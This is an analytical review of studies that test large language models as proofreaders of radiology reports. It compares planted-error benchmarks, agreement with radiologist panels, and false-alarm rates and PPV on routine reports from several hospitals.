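Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues wanted to know whether models catch errors that could harm a patient. They took 256 German reports (104 CT, 104 MRI and 48 X-ray) and translated them into English. A radiologist and a resident then made four altered versions of each, 1,024 in all, with one error per version:

- wrong location, such as a brain lesion that moves from the right frontal lobe to the left
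- a physiologically impossible or nonsensical statement, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain
- an inconsistent diagnosis, such as "progressive" lung cancer in a report whose findings describe stable disease
- an inappropriate recommendation, such as an urgent CT of the lung arteries after a normal chest examination

Two other radiologists checked that each error was a plausible mistake that could affect the patient. The models then had to decide whether each report contained an error and, if so, which of the four types it was. GPT-4.1 detected an error in 66.5% of the reports and Llama 3.3 70B in 54.0%. The "all" columns below come from adding up the counts behind the published rates.

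| Error type | GPT-4.1, CT | GPT-4.1, MRI | GPT-4.1, X-ray | GPT-4.1, all | Llama 3.3, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible statement | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% | 41% | 31% |
| Inconsistent diagnosis | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 79% | 67% |
| Bad recommendation | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% | 78% | 66% |

Balancing the error types makes it easier to see how detection varies between them. GPT-4.1's detection rate ranges from 33.7% for impossible statements in MRI reports to 88.5% for inconsistent diagnoses in CT reports, and a single average would hide that difference. A department that knows its own mix of errors can reweight the results to match. If nine in ten errors were inconsistent diagnoses and one in ten were impossible statements, GPT-4.1's weighted rate would be about 75%.

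Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues conclude that the models recognise formulaic patterns, such as a recommendation that does not suit the findings, but miss errors that take medical reasoning to detect. The pooled figures only partly support this. Both models caught inconsistent diagnoses about as often as bad recommendations, although comparing a diagnosis with the findings surely takes some reasoning. They did clearly worse on impossible statements. Often nothing else in the report contradicts these, so the model has to reject them on medical knowledge alone.

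The article also says that the models miss more than 90% of impossible findings. That figure comes from a stricter score, which requires the model to flag the report and name the right type of error. GPT-4.1 flagged 33.7% of the impossible statements in MRI reports, but it also named the right type of error for only 8.7%. A doctor who receives a flag with the wrong label can still find the error. But a flag counted as a detection even if the model did not point to the faulty words, so some of the 33.7% may be flags raised for the wrong reason.

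### What a test without clean reports leaves out

All 1,024 reports the models judged contained an error, so a program that answered "error" every time would have detected 100% of them, more than either model did. The study had the 256 original reports but did not score the models on them, so the results give no specificity or PPV. A 66.5% detection rate might be useful to a busy department if GPT-4.1 almost never flags a sound report, but few radiologists would keep using it if it flagged half of them.

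Warr and colleagues, who did include clean reports, show that the detection rate alone can be misleading. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a prompt that listed two possible answers, "consistent" and "not consistent", then swapped their order. Detection rose from 80.2% to 96.8%, but the share of clean reports flagged also rose, from 16.3% to 71.1%. On a test of only altered reports, the swap would have looked like a large improvement. Even F1 rose slightly, from 78.0% to 79.1%.

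Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues also ran each model only once, with one prompt, and had no radiologists take the test. They write that a trainee would spot the impossible statements immediately, which may be true, but the study didn't test it. The two radiologists who checked the errors were judging changes they already knew about, which is much easier than finding them in a full report. The article's only human benchmark is a mistake. It compares GPT-4.1's best result with an 82.7% detection rate "for human radiologists" from Gertz and colleagues, but that was GPT-4's rate.

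Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They present their results as a baseline for models without special prompts or training, not as the best the models can do. Other tests of Llama 3.3 70B, by Warr and colleagues, support this. With the plainest prompt tested, the model caught 90.8% of the planted errors and flagged 28.0% of the sound reports. With a longer prompt that also told it to avoid false alarms, it caught 84.6% of the errors and flagged 14.2% of the sound reports. Further training on the task improved its performance again.

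*RadCoT*, a 2026 study of 1,170 real errors and 300 clean reports, tested a prompt that has the model check a report in six steps, much as a radiologist would. The average F1 of seven models rose from 0.77 to 0.85, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.89.

Comparing a new prompt with a baseline does not make up for the missing clean reports, because the new prompt can raise detection just by making the model flag more often. Warr and colleagues also planted no impossible statements, the type of error on which Llama 3.3 did worst.

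The altered reports are public, but nobody seems to have published results on them for a model newer than GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025. Much stronger models have replaced it since. Testing one of them on the 1,024 altered reports and the 256 originals would take 1,280 queries. Scoring each altered report together with its original, as Zhang and Beheshti did with clinical notes, would give no credit to a model that flags everything.

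## The case for treating the model as one more reader

A tester who plants an error in a report knows the right answer, but a hospital's ordinary reports come with no known answer, and specialists who check them often disagree. In one example from Verdone and colleagues, a resident described a 4 mm mass with the features of a complicated cyst (a cyst with debris in its fluid) and classified the examination as BI-RADS 2, benign. GPT-4o flagged the category as too low because its instructions listed an isolated complicated cyst under BI-RADS 3. An attending rejected the flag, reasoning that a complicated cyst is benign. GPT-4o had followed the written criteria and the attending had used specialist judgement, so it is hard to say whose answer should count as correct.

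Such disagreements are common. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed the report on each X-ray. They agreed moderately on how serious a report's errors were, but varied widely in which sentences they corrected and which omissions they noticed. Among the 18 teaching attendings in the breast imaging section that Verdone and colleagues studied, some give the size and position of every cyst, while others write only that both breasts contain benign cysts. If a resident leaves out the measurements, one attending may consider it an error and another may not.

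Some researchers conclude that there is no answer key for errors in clinical reports, and that a score against one expert's labels mostly measures resemblance to that expert. It would be unfair to fail a model for disagreeing with a radiologist if a second radiologist would have disagreed just as often. The test should instead measure whether the model differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue in *AltRA-Test* that this applies to labelling tasks in general. Researchers without an answer key already judge human labels by how well independent readers agree, so they should judge a model's labels the same way.

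A majority vote does not solve the problem, because individual experts also disagree with the majority, and we cannot tell whether a model's score is good without knowing how often they do. The reconstructed votes of the four New York attendings on inconsistent diagnoses give a rough estimate. If each attending is scored against the majority of the other three, a lone dissenter counts as wrong, and in a two-two tie all four do. The 10 lone dissents and 6 ties therefore produce 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 mismatches in 400 votes, so the average attending scores 91.5%. GPT-4o scores 88.0% against the same three-person majorities, only 3.5 points below the average attending.

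### One hundred drafts from New York

Verdone and colleagues released their study as a preprint in September 2025 and later published it in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. They collected 35,755 pairs of breast imaging reports, each consisting of a resident's draft and the attending's final version.

The researchers used 5,000 random pairs to find out what residents get wrong. GPT-4o summarised the differences within each pair, then listed the most common problems across all the summaries. These were unclear descriptions (35%), inconsistent terminology (32%) and missing key findings (28%). Missing or wrong BI-RADS categories were less common (12%). The researchers used this list to define three yes-or-no questions, one each for inconsistent findings, descriptions and diagnoses. A description counts as inconsistent if the draft misuses or omits standard BI-RADS terms.

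GPT-4o thus helped choose the errors it would be tested on. The researchers also looked for types of error that software could detect, so the results may not carry over to other types.

The reader study used 100 other pairs, drawn at random. Each draft had to be complete and cover both a mammogram and a same-day ultrasound. The two versions also had to differ by more than 50 single-character edits. This rule removed drafts that the attending had barely changed, so the sample probably contains more errors than a resident's ordinary work. It has few high-risk cases, with nine reports in BI-RADS 4 and none in 5 or 6.

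Four attendings and four residents judged all 100 pairs independently. The attendings had 2 to 15 years of experience after their specialist training in breast imaging. Three of the residents were in their first year and one was in the second. All eight readers saw the attending's additions to the draft in green and the deletions in red on screen. They answered the three questions before they saw GPT-4o's answers, then rated whether its feedback was helpful. This order matters because readers who see a model's answer first may drift towards it, which would exaggerate their agreement with the model.

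GPT-4o was given two prompts. The first, for findings and descriptions, contained both versions of the report, a list of BI-RADS terms, the criteria for each category, and 15 worked examples from pairs outside the test set. The second, for diagnoses, contained the criteria, some examples, and only the resident's draft of the report. It instructed GPT-4o to check the ultrasound and the mammogram separately, then check that the overall category matched the more severe of the two.

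The readers had more information about diagnoses than GPT-4o did. If the attending had changed a BI-RADS 2 to a 3, the readers could see the change marked in colour, which strongly suggested that the original category did not fit.

### Replacing each reader in turn

GPT-4o matched the attending majority on only 78.3% of reports for descriptions, leaving out ties, compared with just over 90% for findings and diagnoses. To find out whether it fitted in with the whole panel, Verdone and colleagues did the following for each type of error:

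1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the eight human readers.
2. Take out one reader's answers, put GPT-4o's in their place and calculate alpha again.
3. Put that reader back and repeat the swap for each of the other seven.
4. Subtract the original alpha from each of the eight new ones, and average the eight differences.

The average is the substitution gap. It is negative if GPT-4o lowers the panel's agreement and positive if it raises it.

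In an invented example, three readers and a model judge the same ten reports. Reader A flags reports 1, 2 and 3, reader B flags 1 and 2, and reader C flags 1 and 4. The model flags 1, 2 and 5.

| Panel | Pairs of answers that disagree, of 30 | Alpha | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0.46 | |
| Model, B, C | 6 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| A, model, C | 8 | 0.34 | −0.12 |
| A, B, model | 4 | 0.67 | +0.21 |

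The substitution gap is the average of the three changes, +0.03. The average alone doesn't show that the model fits in about as well as A, worse than B and better than C.

With only 100 reports, part of any gap is due to chance. Verdone and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much. In its usual form, a computer draws 100 reports at random from the original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results give the 95% confidence interval.

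They also ran a permutation test with 10,000 rounds. If the model were interchangeable with the readers, it would not matter which set of answers carried the model's name. In each round, the computer shuffles the names at random and recalculates the gap between the model and the readers. The p-value is the share of rounds in which this gap is at least as large as the real one.

| Error type | Alpha, eight readers (95% interval) | Substitution gap (95% interval) | p |
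|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent findings | 0.767 (0.679 to 0.842) | −0.004 (−0.019 to 0.008) | 0.875 |
| Inconsistent descriptions | 0.595 (0.506 to 0.680) | −0.013 (−0.037 to 0.008) | 0.626 |
| Inconsistent diagnoses | 0.567 (0.395 to 0.695) | 0.002 (−0.030 to 0.028) | 0.751 |

The preprint's abstract gives the range of the gaps as −0.004 to 0.002. This omits the largest of the three gaps, −0.013 for descriptions, which appears in both the results section and the supplementary table. A person who read only the abstract would think the worst result was about a third of its real size. The omission does not change the conclusion much, since −0.013 is also small and its interval includes zero.

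This approach and a test with an answer key also differ most on descriptions. GPT-4o disagreed with the attending majority on 20 of 92 reports, so if the majority were treated as correct, its error rate would be more than one in five, which is poor for a proofreader. But the readers did not agree well with one another either, and replacing a reader with GPT-4o hardly changed the level of agreement. Verdone and colleagues found that most disagreements with GPT-4o were about whether a change of wording mattered clinically or was only stylistic. A model cannot score much higher on such questions without learning the habits of particular attendings.

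These results support the fairly narrow claim that, in a mixed panel of attendings and residents, GPT-4o disagreed with the others about as much as a typical member did. The gaps were less favourable to GPT-4o when the panel consisted only of attendings. The study did not define in advance how large a drop would count as a failure, and a small gap in a panel of eight may be weaker evidence than it seems.

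### Adding a reader instead of replacing one

Verdone and colleagues at one point describe their result as the effect of "adding" GPT-4o to the panel, but in their method GPT-4o replaced readers. Another study from New York University, *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (Rasromani, Kang and colleagues, 2025), did add the model to the panel. The study used CT and MRI reports of cysts in the pancreas, a few of which turn into cancer. The models extracted details such as a cyst's size and growth from each report, and fixed rules turned these details into one of three grades of risk. The study did not test whether the models could find errors in the reports.

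Three radiologists graded 100 of the reports. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.888 (95% interval 0.795 to 0.959). It was 0.897 with GPT-4o as a fourth reader, and 0.893 with a small open DeepSeek model that the researchers had trained on GPT-4o's output. Neither change was statistically significant.

When adding a model to the group of readers raises kappa, the model agrees with the readers slightly more than they agree with one another. The individual comparisons support this. GPT-4o's kappa with each of the three radiologists was 0.936, 0.891 and 0.889, an average of 0.905.

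Adding the model to a panel gives it less weight in the panel's kappa than replacing a reader with it. Three radiologists form three pairs, and adding the model as a fourth reader creates three more, so half of the pairs include the model. If the model had replaced one of the three radiologists instead, two of the three pairs would have included it, and the same difference between model and readers would have changed kappa by about a third more. The designs differ less in a panel of eight, where replacing a reader puts the model in 7 of the 28 pairs and adding it as a ninth puts it in 8 of 36.

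Replacement has two other advantages. The panel stays the same size, and each swap shows separately whether the model agrees with the other readers more or less than the reader it replaced. Adding a model gives a single figure that still includes all the disagreements between the human readers.

A more serious weakness of the cyst study is that the radiologists saw the model's grade for each report and said whether they agreed with it before giving their own. A radiologist who was unsure whether a cyst was low-risk or worrisome could accept the model's grade, which would have raised the model's agreement with that reader. Some of the 0.897 may come from this.

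The radiologists differed among themselves on seven of the 100 reports, mostly because the wording was ambiguous or because they had calculated a cyst's growth rate differently. Models and radiologists disagreed on the same seven and one more. That eighth report read "There is enhancing mural nodules or solid components", probably with a "no" missing. All three radiologists chose a different grade from both models, which may have taken the sentence literally. A proofreading model should catch this kind of slip, but agreement on risk grades does not measure whether it would.

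### Turning the comparison into a pass or fail

The method of replacing a human with a model and recalculating agreement predates both New York studies. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) measured how Krippendorff's alpha changed when a model's labels replaced some of one person's. Later work added explicit criteria for passing.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025) propose a "Statistical Turing Test" in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*. They replace each person in turn, as Verdone and colleagues did, but they test for equivalence. The data must show that the change in alpha lies within a set limit in either direction, and failing to find a significant difference is not enough. A low p-value is therefore a pass, the reverse of how p-values work in the New York studies. Their model passed on a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) and failed on a set of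 fact-checking labels (p = 0.155).

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with one person at a time. The test leaves out that person's labels and checks, item by item, whether the model or the person agrees with more of the others. For example, if the three remaining attendings vote yes, yes and no, a yes agrees with two of them and a no with one. The test then compares how often the model does at least as well as the person with how often the person does at least as well as the model. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. It beats the person if it comes out significantly ahead with that allowance, and it passes if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of the paper's ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed.

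Both of these tests need the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange in a busy hospital. The test by Omar and colleagues needs at least three human labels per report, but different people can label different reports. A computer repeatedly draws a random sample of reports and a few human labels for each, replaces one label per report with the model's, and compares alpha before and after the swap. The model passes if the data rule out, at the 5% level, a drop in alpha larger than a set margin.

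The margin depends on how much the humans disagree. By default, the model may increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04. With an alpha of 0.90, it may fall by only 0.01. The margin is also smaller for larger panels because a single swap has less effect. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement among the readers for a model to preserve.

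In a test of 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95 (47%). Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a model's pass on one kind of clinical report is weak evidence that it will pass on another.

Models have also done clearly worse than human readers on clinical text. In *Utilizing a domain-specific large language model for LI-RADS v2018 categorization*, a model called LiverAI sorted 117 findings from liver MRI reports by how likely they were to be cancer. Its kappa with the expert consensus was 0.54, while two radiologists working independently reached 0.82 and 0.86.

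A model can fail this test even when the experts agree poorly with one another. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians compared discharge notes written by different models. Their alpha was only 0.326, and any two physicians preferred the same model's note in 62% to 74% of direct comparisons, where 50% would be chance. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, also judged the notes and agreed with individual physicians only 46% to 58% of the time, so every physician agreed more often with each of the other eight than with Qwen.

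## The case for counting true and false alarms on real reports

A model can agree with a panel of radiologists as well as they agree with one another and still raise too many false alarms in daily work. Panels, like tests with planted errors, mostly judge reports that researchers chose or altered so that many of them contain an error. Serious errors are rarer in ordinary reports. If one report in a hundred contains a serious error, a model that checks 100 reports has one such error to find and 99 reports on which it could raise a false alarm.

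Researchers who start from this fact ask how many flags a radiologist must read to find one true error. Each false alarm takes a minute or so to check. The greater danger is alert fatigue, in which doctors who have dismissed many false alarms begin to dismiss true ones as well. Errors then go uncorrected, however sensitive the model was in a test. These researchers would therefore run the model on unaltered reports and have doctors check every flag. This tests the model on the errors radiologists really make, at the rate they make them, and nobody has to read the many reports that the model left unflagged.

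### How prevalence determines PPV

Suppose a share P of reports contain an error. The model correctly flags sensitivity × P of all reports and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − P) of them. PPV is the correct flags divided by all flags:

PPV = (sensitivity × P) / (sensitivity × P + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P))

One of the small models that Warr and colleagues trained on PET/CT reports had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 94.4% and flagged 5.8% of error-free reports. Its specificity was therefore 94.2% and its sensitivity 94.6%. The next table applies the formula to these figures, assuming the model would find real errors as often as planted ones.

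| Reports with an error | True flags per 1,000 reports | False alarms per 1,000 reports | PPV | Flags read per true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 473 | 29 | 94% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 47 | 55 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 9 | 57 | 14% | 7.1 |

Dividing false alarms by true flags gives a form that is easier to reason with:

false alarms per true error = (1 − specificity) / sensitivity × (1 − P) / P

At 1% prevalence the last factor is 99, so a small change in specificity affects PPV far more than a small change in sensitivity. Finding every error would raise this model's PPV only from 14% to 15%, while halving its false alarms would raise it to 25%. For half of its flags to be right, the model could flag no more than about one in a hundred error-free reports.

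A small test cannot measure a rate that low precisely. Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms on only 100 error-free reports. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 3% of those and found 83% of the errors. The 95% Wilson interval for the 3% runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. At 1% prevalence, and treating the 83% as a rate per report, PPV could be from 9% to 45%, so a radiologist might have to read between about two and eleven flags for each true error.

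### Ten thousand head CT reports

In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Yonsei University in South Korea first planted errors in head CT reports. GPT-4 caught 84% of the interpretive errors, almost as high a rate as for factual ones. The group then ran GPT-4 on 10,000 unaltered head CT reports from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Physicians had deemed all 10,000 reports free of errors.

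GPT-4 found 96 real errors in the reports, about one per hundred, with a PPV of 0.05, so it must have raised about 1,900 flags, or about 19 false alarms for every true error. The group later reported a PPV of 6%, with roughly 15 false alarms per true error. If each flag concerned a different report, GPT-4 flagged between 15% and 18% of the error-free reports. A model with that specificity would look respectable in a test where half of the reports contain errors.

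Kim and colleagues judged 14% of the false alarms potentially beneficial. According to *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, a news summary of the study, these flags led to clearer wording, better grammar or the addition of a missing detail. Counting them as worthwhile raises the share of worthwhile flags from 5% to about 18%, but the radiologist would still have to read and discard about four in five.

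According to AuntMinnie's *GPT-4 could prove useful proofreading CT reports*, the researchers' explanation is that an impression also ranks findings by importance. GPT-4 could check facts but handled this ranking badly. It missed more errors and raised more false alarms in reports with more items in the impression.

### A pipeline in three steps

In their 2026 study, Kim and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by dividing the work among several prompts. They drew 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, and left out any report that a physician had already marked as erroneous. The preprint, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, prints the prompts. The full pipeline works as follows:

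1. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, copies out the findings and the impression. It adds any later corrections to the section they amend, discards everything else (patient history, technique, headers) and replaces dates with a placeholder.
2. OpenAI's o3, a much more expensive model, looks for clinically significant errors that a reader could identify without the images, such as two statements that contradict each other. It quotes the faulty statement and gives a short reason.
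3. In a separate session, o3 receives the report and the suspected error and decides whether the error is real. The prompt sets a high bar: the mistake must be so obvious that all trained radiologists would agree on it. Differences of judgement do not count, nor do disagreements about what belongs in the impression.

They compared this pipeline with a single prompt that gave o3 the whole report, and with a two-step version in which o3 received the extracted text but detected and checked errors in one prompt.

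| | True errors | False alarms | PPV (95% interval) | Flags read per true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% (3.3 to 10.7) | 16 |
| Two steps | 13 | 151 | 7.9% (4.3 to 13.2) | 13 |
| Three steps | 14 | 74 | 15.9% (9.0 to 25.2) | 6 |

The three-step pipeline more than halved the false alarms and lost no true errors. Some of those errors were serious. One brain MRI report described a 7 mm lesion in the left parietal lobe, but its impression placed a possible abscess or tumour in the right parietal lobe. In another report, the findings described blood flow in the right carotid artery as consistent with no narrowing, but the impression read "Right ICA stenosis".

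The three-step pipeline may be worth its cost even with a PPV of 16%. Kim and colleagues estimate from American salaries that a minute of a radiologist's time costs $4.74. If each flag takes a minute to check, the pipeline costs about $30 per true error found, including the charges for the models, compared with about $76 for the single prompt. That is a small cost for catching an error such as a brain lesion reported on the wrong side. But the estimate uses one minute for every flag, and the flags that survive three steps may take longer to judge. Kim and colleagues also consider the number of alerts too high for a busy department.

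Two radiologists classified 30 randomly chosen false alarms from each version. Some of the single prompt's mistakes were crude. In one report, it flagged the dates of two earlier scans as contradictory, although both were correct. The two-step version still made mistakes, such as flagging a contradiction between "normal" great vessels in the chest section and a compressed vein in the abdomen section.

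The three-step sample had no such mismatches. In 16 of its 30 false alarms, o3 replaced acceptable wording with a preferred term and listed the original as an error. In another 13, it asserted a contradiction that the report did not support. The last was a side effect of the extraction step. The first two kinds made up a larger share of false alarms than before, but scaling up the samples gives roughly 72 of them with three steps, compared with 137 with one prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing these subtler mistakes.

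It is less clear which step produced the gain. Kim and colleagues attribute much of it to the separate check in step 3. But the preprint lists 88 calls to the checking prompt, the same as the number of flags left at the end. The two numbers also match in both of the smaller datasets, at 15 in one and 19 in the other. If those were all the calls, step 3 rejected nothing, and the fall from 151 false alarms to 74 came from giving o3 a shorter prompt that asked only for detection.

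The choice of model mattered about as much as the extra steps. When Kim and colleagues replaced o3 with the cheaper o4-mini, PPV fell to 8.1%, close to that of the two-step version with o3. They also tested the pipeline on 300 reports from each of two public chest X-ray collections. The three-step version had a PPV of 13% in one and 11% in the other, but each figure is based on only two true errors.

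### Ninety-five thousand reports from Kunming

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, the Chinese multicentre evaluation, gives a far higher PPV. Two senior radiologists independently read the text of 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from three months at a hospital in Kunming, and settled disagreements by consensus. They found at least one error in 4,431 reports, or 4.6%. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, then checked every report. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99, and its PPV was 0.90, so about nine in ten of the reports it flagged contained an error.

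These figures are consistent only if specificity was close to 99.5%, because exactly 99% would give a PPV of 83%. Any specificity between 98.5% and 99.5% rounds to 0.99, which at this prevalence gives a PPV anywhere from 76% to 91%. A study of real reports needs to publish its counts, or at least another decimal place, so that readers can check its PPV.

A PPV of 0.90 corresponds to about 490 false alarms among 91,151 sound reports. If one model can do this on routine reports, proofreading models need not produce large numbers of false alarms even when errors are rare, and the Yonsei results may reflect the particular models and prompts used. This comparison depends on whether the two studies counted the same thing.

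### Why PPV was 16% in one study and 90% in the other

The three-step pipeline raised 5.3 false alarms per true error and Qwen3 about 0.11, a 48-fold difference. By the second formula above, prevalence accounts for a factor of 3.4, because Kunming had 21 sound reports for every faulty one and the Yonsei sample had 70, assuming the pipeline found every error. The remaining factor of 14 comes from the false-alarm rate, which was 7.5% of sound reports for the pipeline and 0.5% for Qwen3. At the Yonsei prevalence, Qwen3's PPV would still be about 72%, while the pipeline's would be at most 39% at the Kunming prevalence.

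Prevalence in turn depends on what counts as an error. The Kunming radiologists counted typing mistakes, misnumbered items in the impression, wrong units and confusing punctuation as errors, whereas Kim and colleagues counted typing mistakes as false alarms. *RadCLARE* suggests how much this matters. It lists spelling mistakes in 4.13% of 571,264 reports from before the checker came into use, and confusions of side in 0.06%. These rates seem to come from the checker's own flags, and they are hard to reconcile with the 506 errors that experts found in 1,000 of the same reports. But spelling mistakes were also the most common type of error the experts found, at 310 of the 506.

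Relabelling the Yonsei flags would not close the gap. None of the 30 false alarms sampled from the three-step pipeline concerned spelling, abbreviations or formatting. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for 0 out of 30 is 11%, so up to about eight of the 74 false alarms might be of this kind. Counting all eight as true would raise PPV to 25%. The definition of an error has more influence through the prompt. The Yonsei prompt asked only for clinically significant errors, so o3 was unlikely to flag the many small slips that are easy to find and confirm.

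Qwen3's results by type of error support the same conclusion. Its precision was 1.00 for the group that includes numbering, units and punctuation, 0.83 for omissions and 0.75 for contradictions between findings and impression. Contradictions are closest to what the Yonsei pipeline was looking for, and 0.75 is far above 0.16. The 0.75 may also overstate false alarms, because a genuine error that Qwen3 put in the wrong category counts as one. Omissions are harder to compare, because in Kunming a finding left out of the impression counted as an error, whereas the Yonsei checking prompt excluded disputes about what the impression should include.

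The two studies also labelled errors differently, which affects the comparison between them in both directions. The Kunming radiologists labelled the texts without seeing the model's output, so if Qwen3 found a real error that both of them had missed, it counted as a false alarm. In the Yonsei study, doctors judged each of the model's flags and could give credit for an error that nobody had noticed. But they counted a flag as false if they could not confirm it on the images, which the Kunming radiologists never opened. Kim and colleagues therefore regard their PPV as a lower bound.

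Newer technology explains little, since o3 and this version of Qwen3 both date from 2025. The Kunming team chose Qwen3 because it came first among five models tested on 10,000 reports from the same cohort, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing the best of five on so many reports should inflate its score only slightly. But Qwen3's accuracy was 0.96 on those reports, compared with 0.99 on the full cohort. At 4.6% prevalence, a system that never flagged anything would also score about 0.96.

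An accuracy of 0.96 means about 400 mistakes in 10,000 reports, but Qwen3 made only 644 mistakes in 95,908 labels across the full cohort, which includes those reports. The 10,000 reports contained a larger share of MRI, where Qwen3 did worst, but at its final error rates for each type of scan, that mix would produce only about 74 mistakes. The article does not explain the difference. If Qwen3 already had a sensitivity of 99% in the first comparison, its PPV there was only a little over 50%. The researchers may have improved the prompt after that comparison. If they used reports from the cohort to do so, the PPV of 0.90 comes from a system partly tuned on its own test data.

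The model's results also agree surprisingly closely with the reference standard, given that the two radiologists had agreed less well with each other before they reached consensus. Even so, the Kunming study is the stronger evidence that a model can proofread routine reports with few false alarms, if small slips count as errors. The Yonsei result is the better guide for a department that wants alerts only for clinically significant errors, at least with the models of 2025.

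### Errors among the unflagged reports

PPV does not count missed errors. A tool that flagged only the most blatant contradiction in 1,000 reports would have a PPV of 100%, so a study also needs to show how many errors the tool missed.

Kim and colleagues had doctors check only the flagged reports, a design known as partial verification. This provides the true and false positives needed to calculate PPV, but sensitivity can't be calculated because nobody read the reports that none of the three versions flagged. The three-step pipeline found every error that the shorter versions found, but all three relied on o3 and may have missed the same errors. The pipeline's sensitivity would be 70% if they all missed six errors and 28% if they all missed 36. The test by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues included no sound reports, so it can measure sensitivity but not PPV.

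The Kunming radiologists closed the gap by reading everything. At a minute per report, that would take each of them nearly 1,600 hours. A cheaper solution is to have radiologists read a random sample of the unflagged reports and scale up what they find:

- missed errors = unflagged reports × share of the sample with an error
- sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + missed errors)

In the head CT study, GPT-4 left about 8,100 reports unflagged. Suppose radiologists had read 1,000 of these and found an error in five. They would estimate about 40 missed errors and a sensitivity of 96 / (96 + 40), or about 70%. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 1,000 runs from 0.2% to 1.2%, which puts sensitivity between 50% and 85%. This range is wide for 1,000 readings, but radiologists could not estimate sensitivity without reading a sample of the unflagged reports.

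Testers can narrow the range by reading a larger share of the reports that are more likely to contain an error, such as those a second model flags. They then have to weight each group by its true size, or the estimate will be too pessimistic. Mixing in some flagged reports without marking them also helps keep the radiologists from expecting to find no errors.

The labels in the sample have to be very accurate. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025), a study of reference labels created by language models, found that at low prevalence wrong labels distort measured sensitivity more than specificity. In the head CT example, if a reader, human or model, wrongly labelled 1% of sound reports as faulty, the 8,100 unflagged reports would seem to contain 81 missed errors even if GPT-4 had missed none, and its sensitivity would appear to be 54%.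 A second radiologist should therefore confirm every error found in the sample before anyone scales up the count.

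## What counts as a real error when experts disagree

When a second radiologist checks the first one's labels, the two sometimes disagree, so researchers need a rule for deciding which reports count as faulty. The choice of rule can change a model's score by more than 30 points.

In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun and colleagues ran GPT-4 and a specially trained version of Llama 3 70B on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports from heart failure patients in New York. In 606 reports, both models flagged an error and agreed on its type. Two radiologists then reviewed 200 of these, 50 for each error type.

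| Type of error | Both radiologists confirm | Only one confirms | Neither confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| Left/right | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| Interval change | 15 | 31 | 4 |
| Negation | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| All | 99 | 64 | 37 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is 49.5% if a flagged error counts as real only when both radiologists confirm it, and 81.5% if one confirmation is enough. Using each radiologist's judgments alone gives an average PPV of 65.5%. Adding more readers would widen the gap between the two rules' results, because all of them would be less likely to confirm an error and at least one would be more likely to.

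The rule for handling disagreements hardly matters for transcription errors, but for interval changes it moves PPV from 30% to 92%. The two radiologists agreed on only 19 of the 50 interval-change reports, less than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa of −0.30). The definition probably contributed, because it covered any modification that alters key details of the report, and one radiologist may have read that far more broadly than the other.

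Experts disagree less about planted errors than about errors in real reports. When Sun and colleagues had two experts check the errors in 198 reports that GPT-4 had written, Cohen's kappa was 0.734. Over the 200 real reports, Fleiss' kappa works out at 0.29. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the second expert was a different person and the question was slightly different.

### The signed report as the answer key

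The easiest reference standard to obtain is the attending's final report, which the hospital already has. Using it means assuming that the attending was right and that every change to the draft corrected an error.

Verdone and colleagues used the final reports as the standard for findings and descriptions, and nobody reviewed the images again. They acknowledge that these reports sometimes use "nodule" instead of the BI-RADS term "mass", or the outdated "cluster" instead of "group". A resident who correctly wrote "mass" in such a case would differ from the standard.

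Signed reports also contain more serious mistakes. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* studies MAIRA-X, an AI system that drafts reports. Nine Mayo Clinic radiologists reviewed its drafts and the original signed reports for 561 examinations. They had the images but did not know which reports were AI drafts. They found at least one error in about 15% of their readings of signed reports. A standard made from such reports penalises a model for finding an error that the attending overlooked, and gives too much credit to a model that merely lists the differences between two texts.

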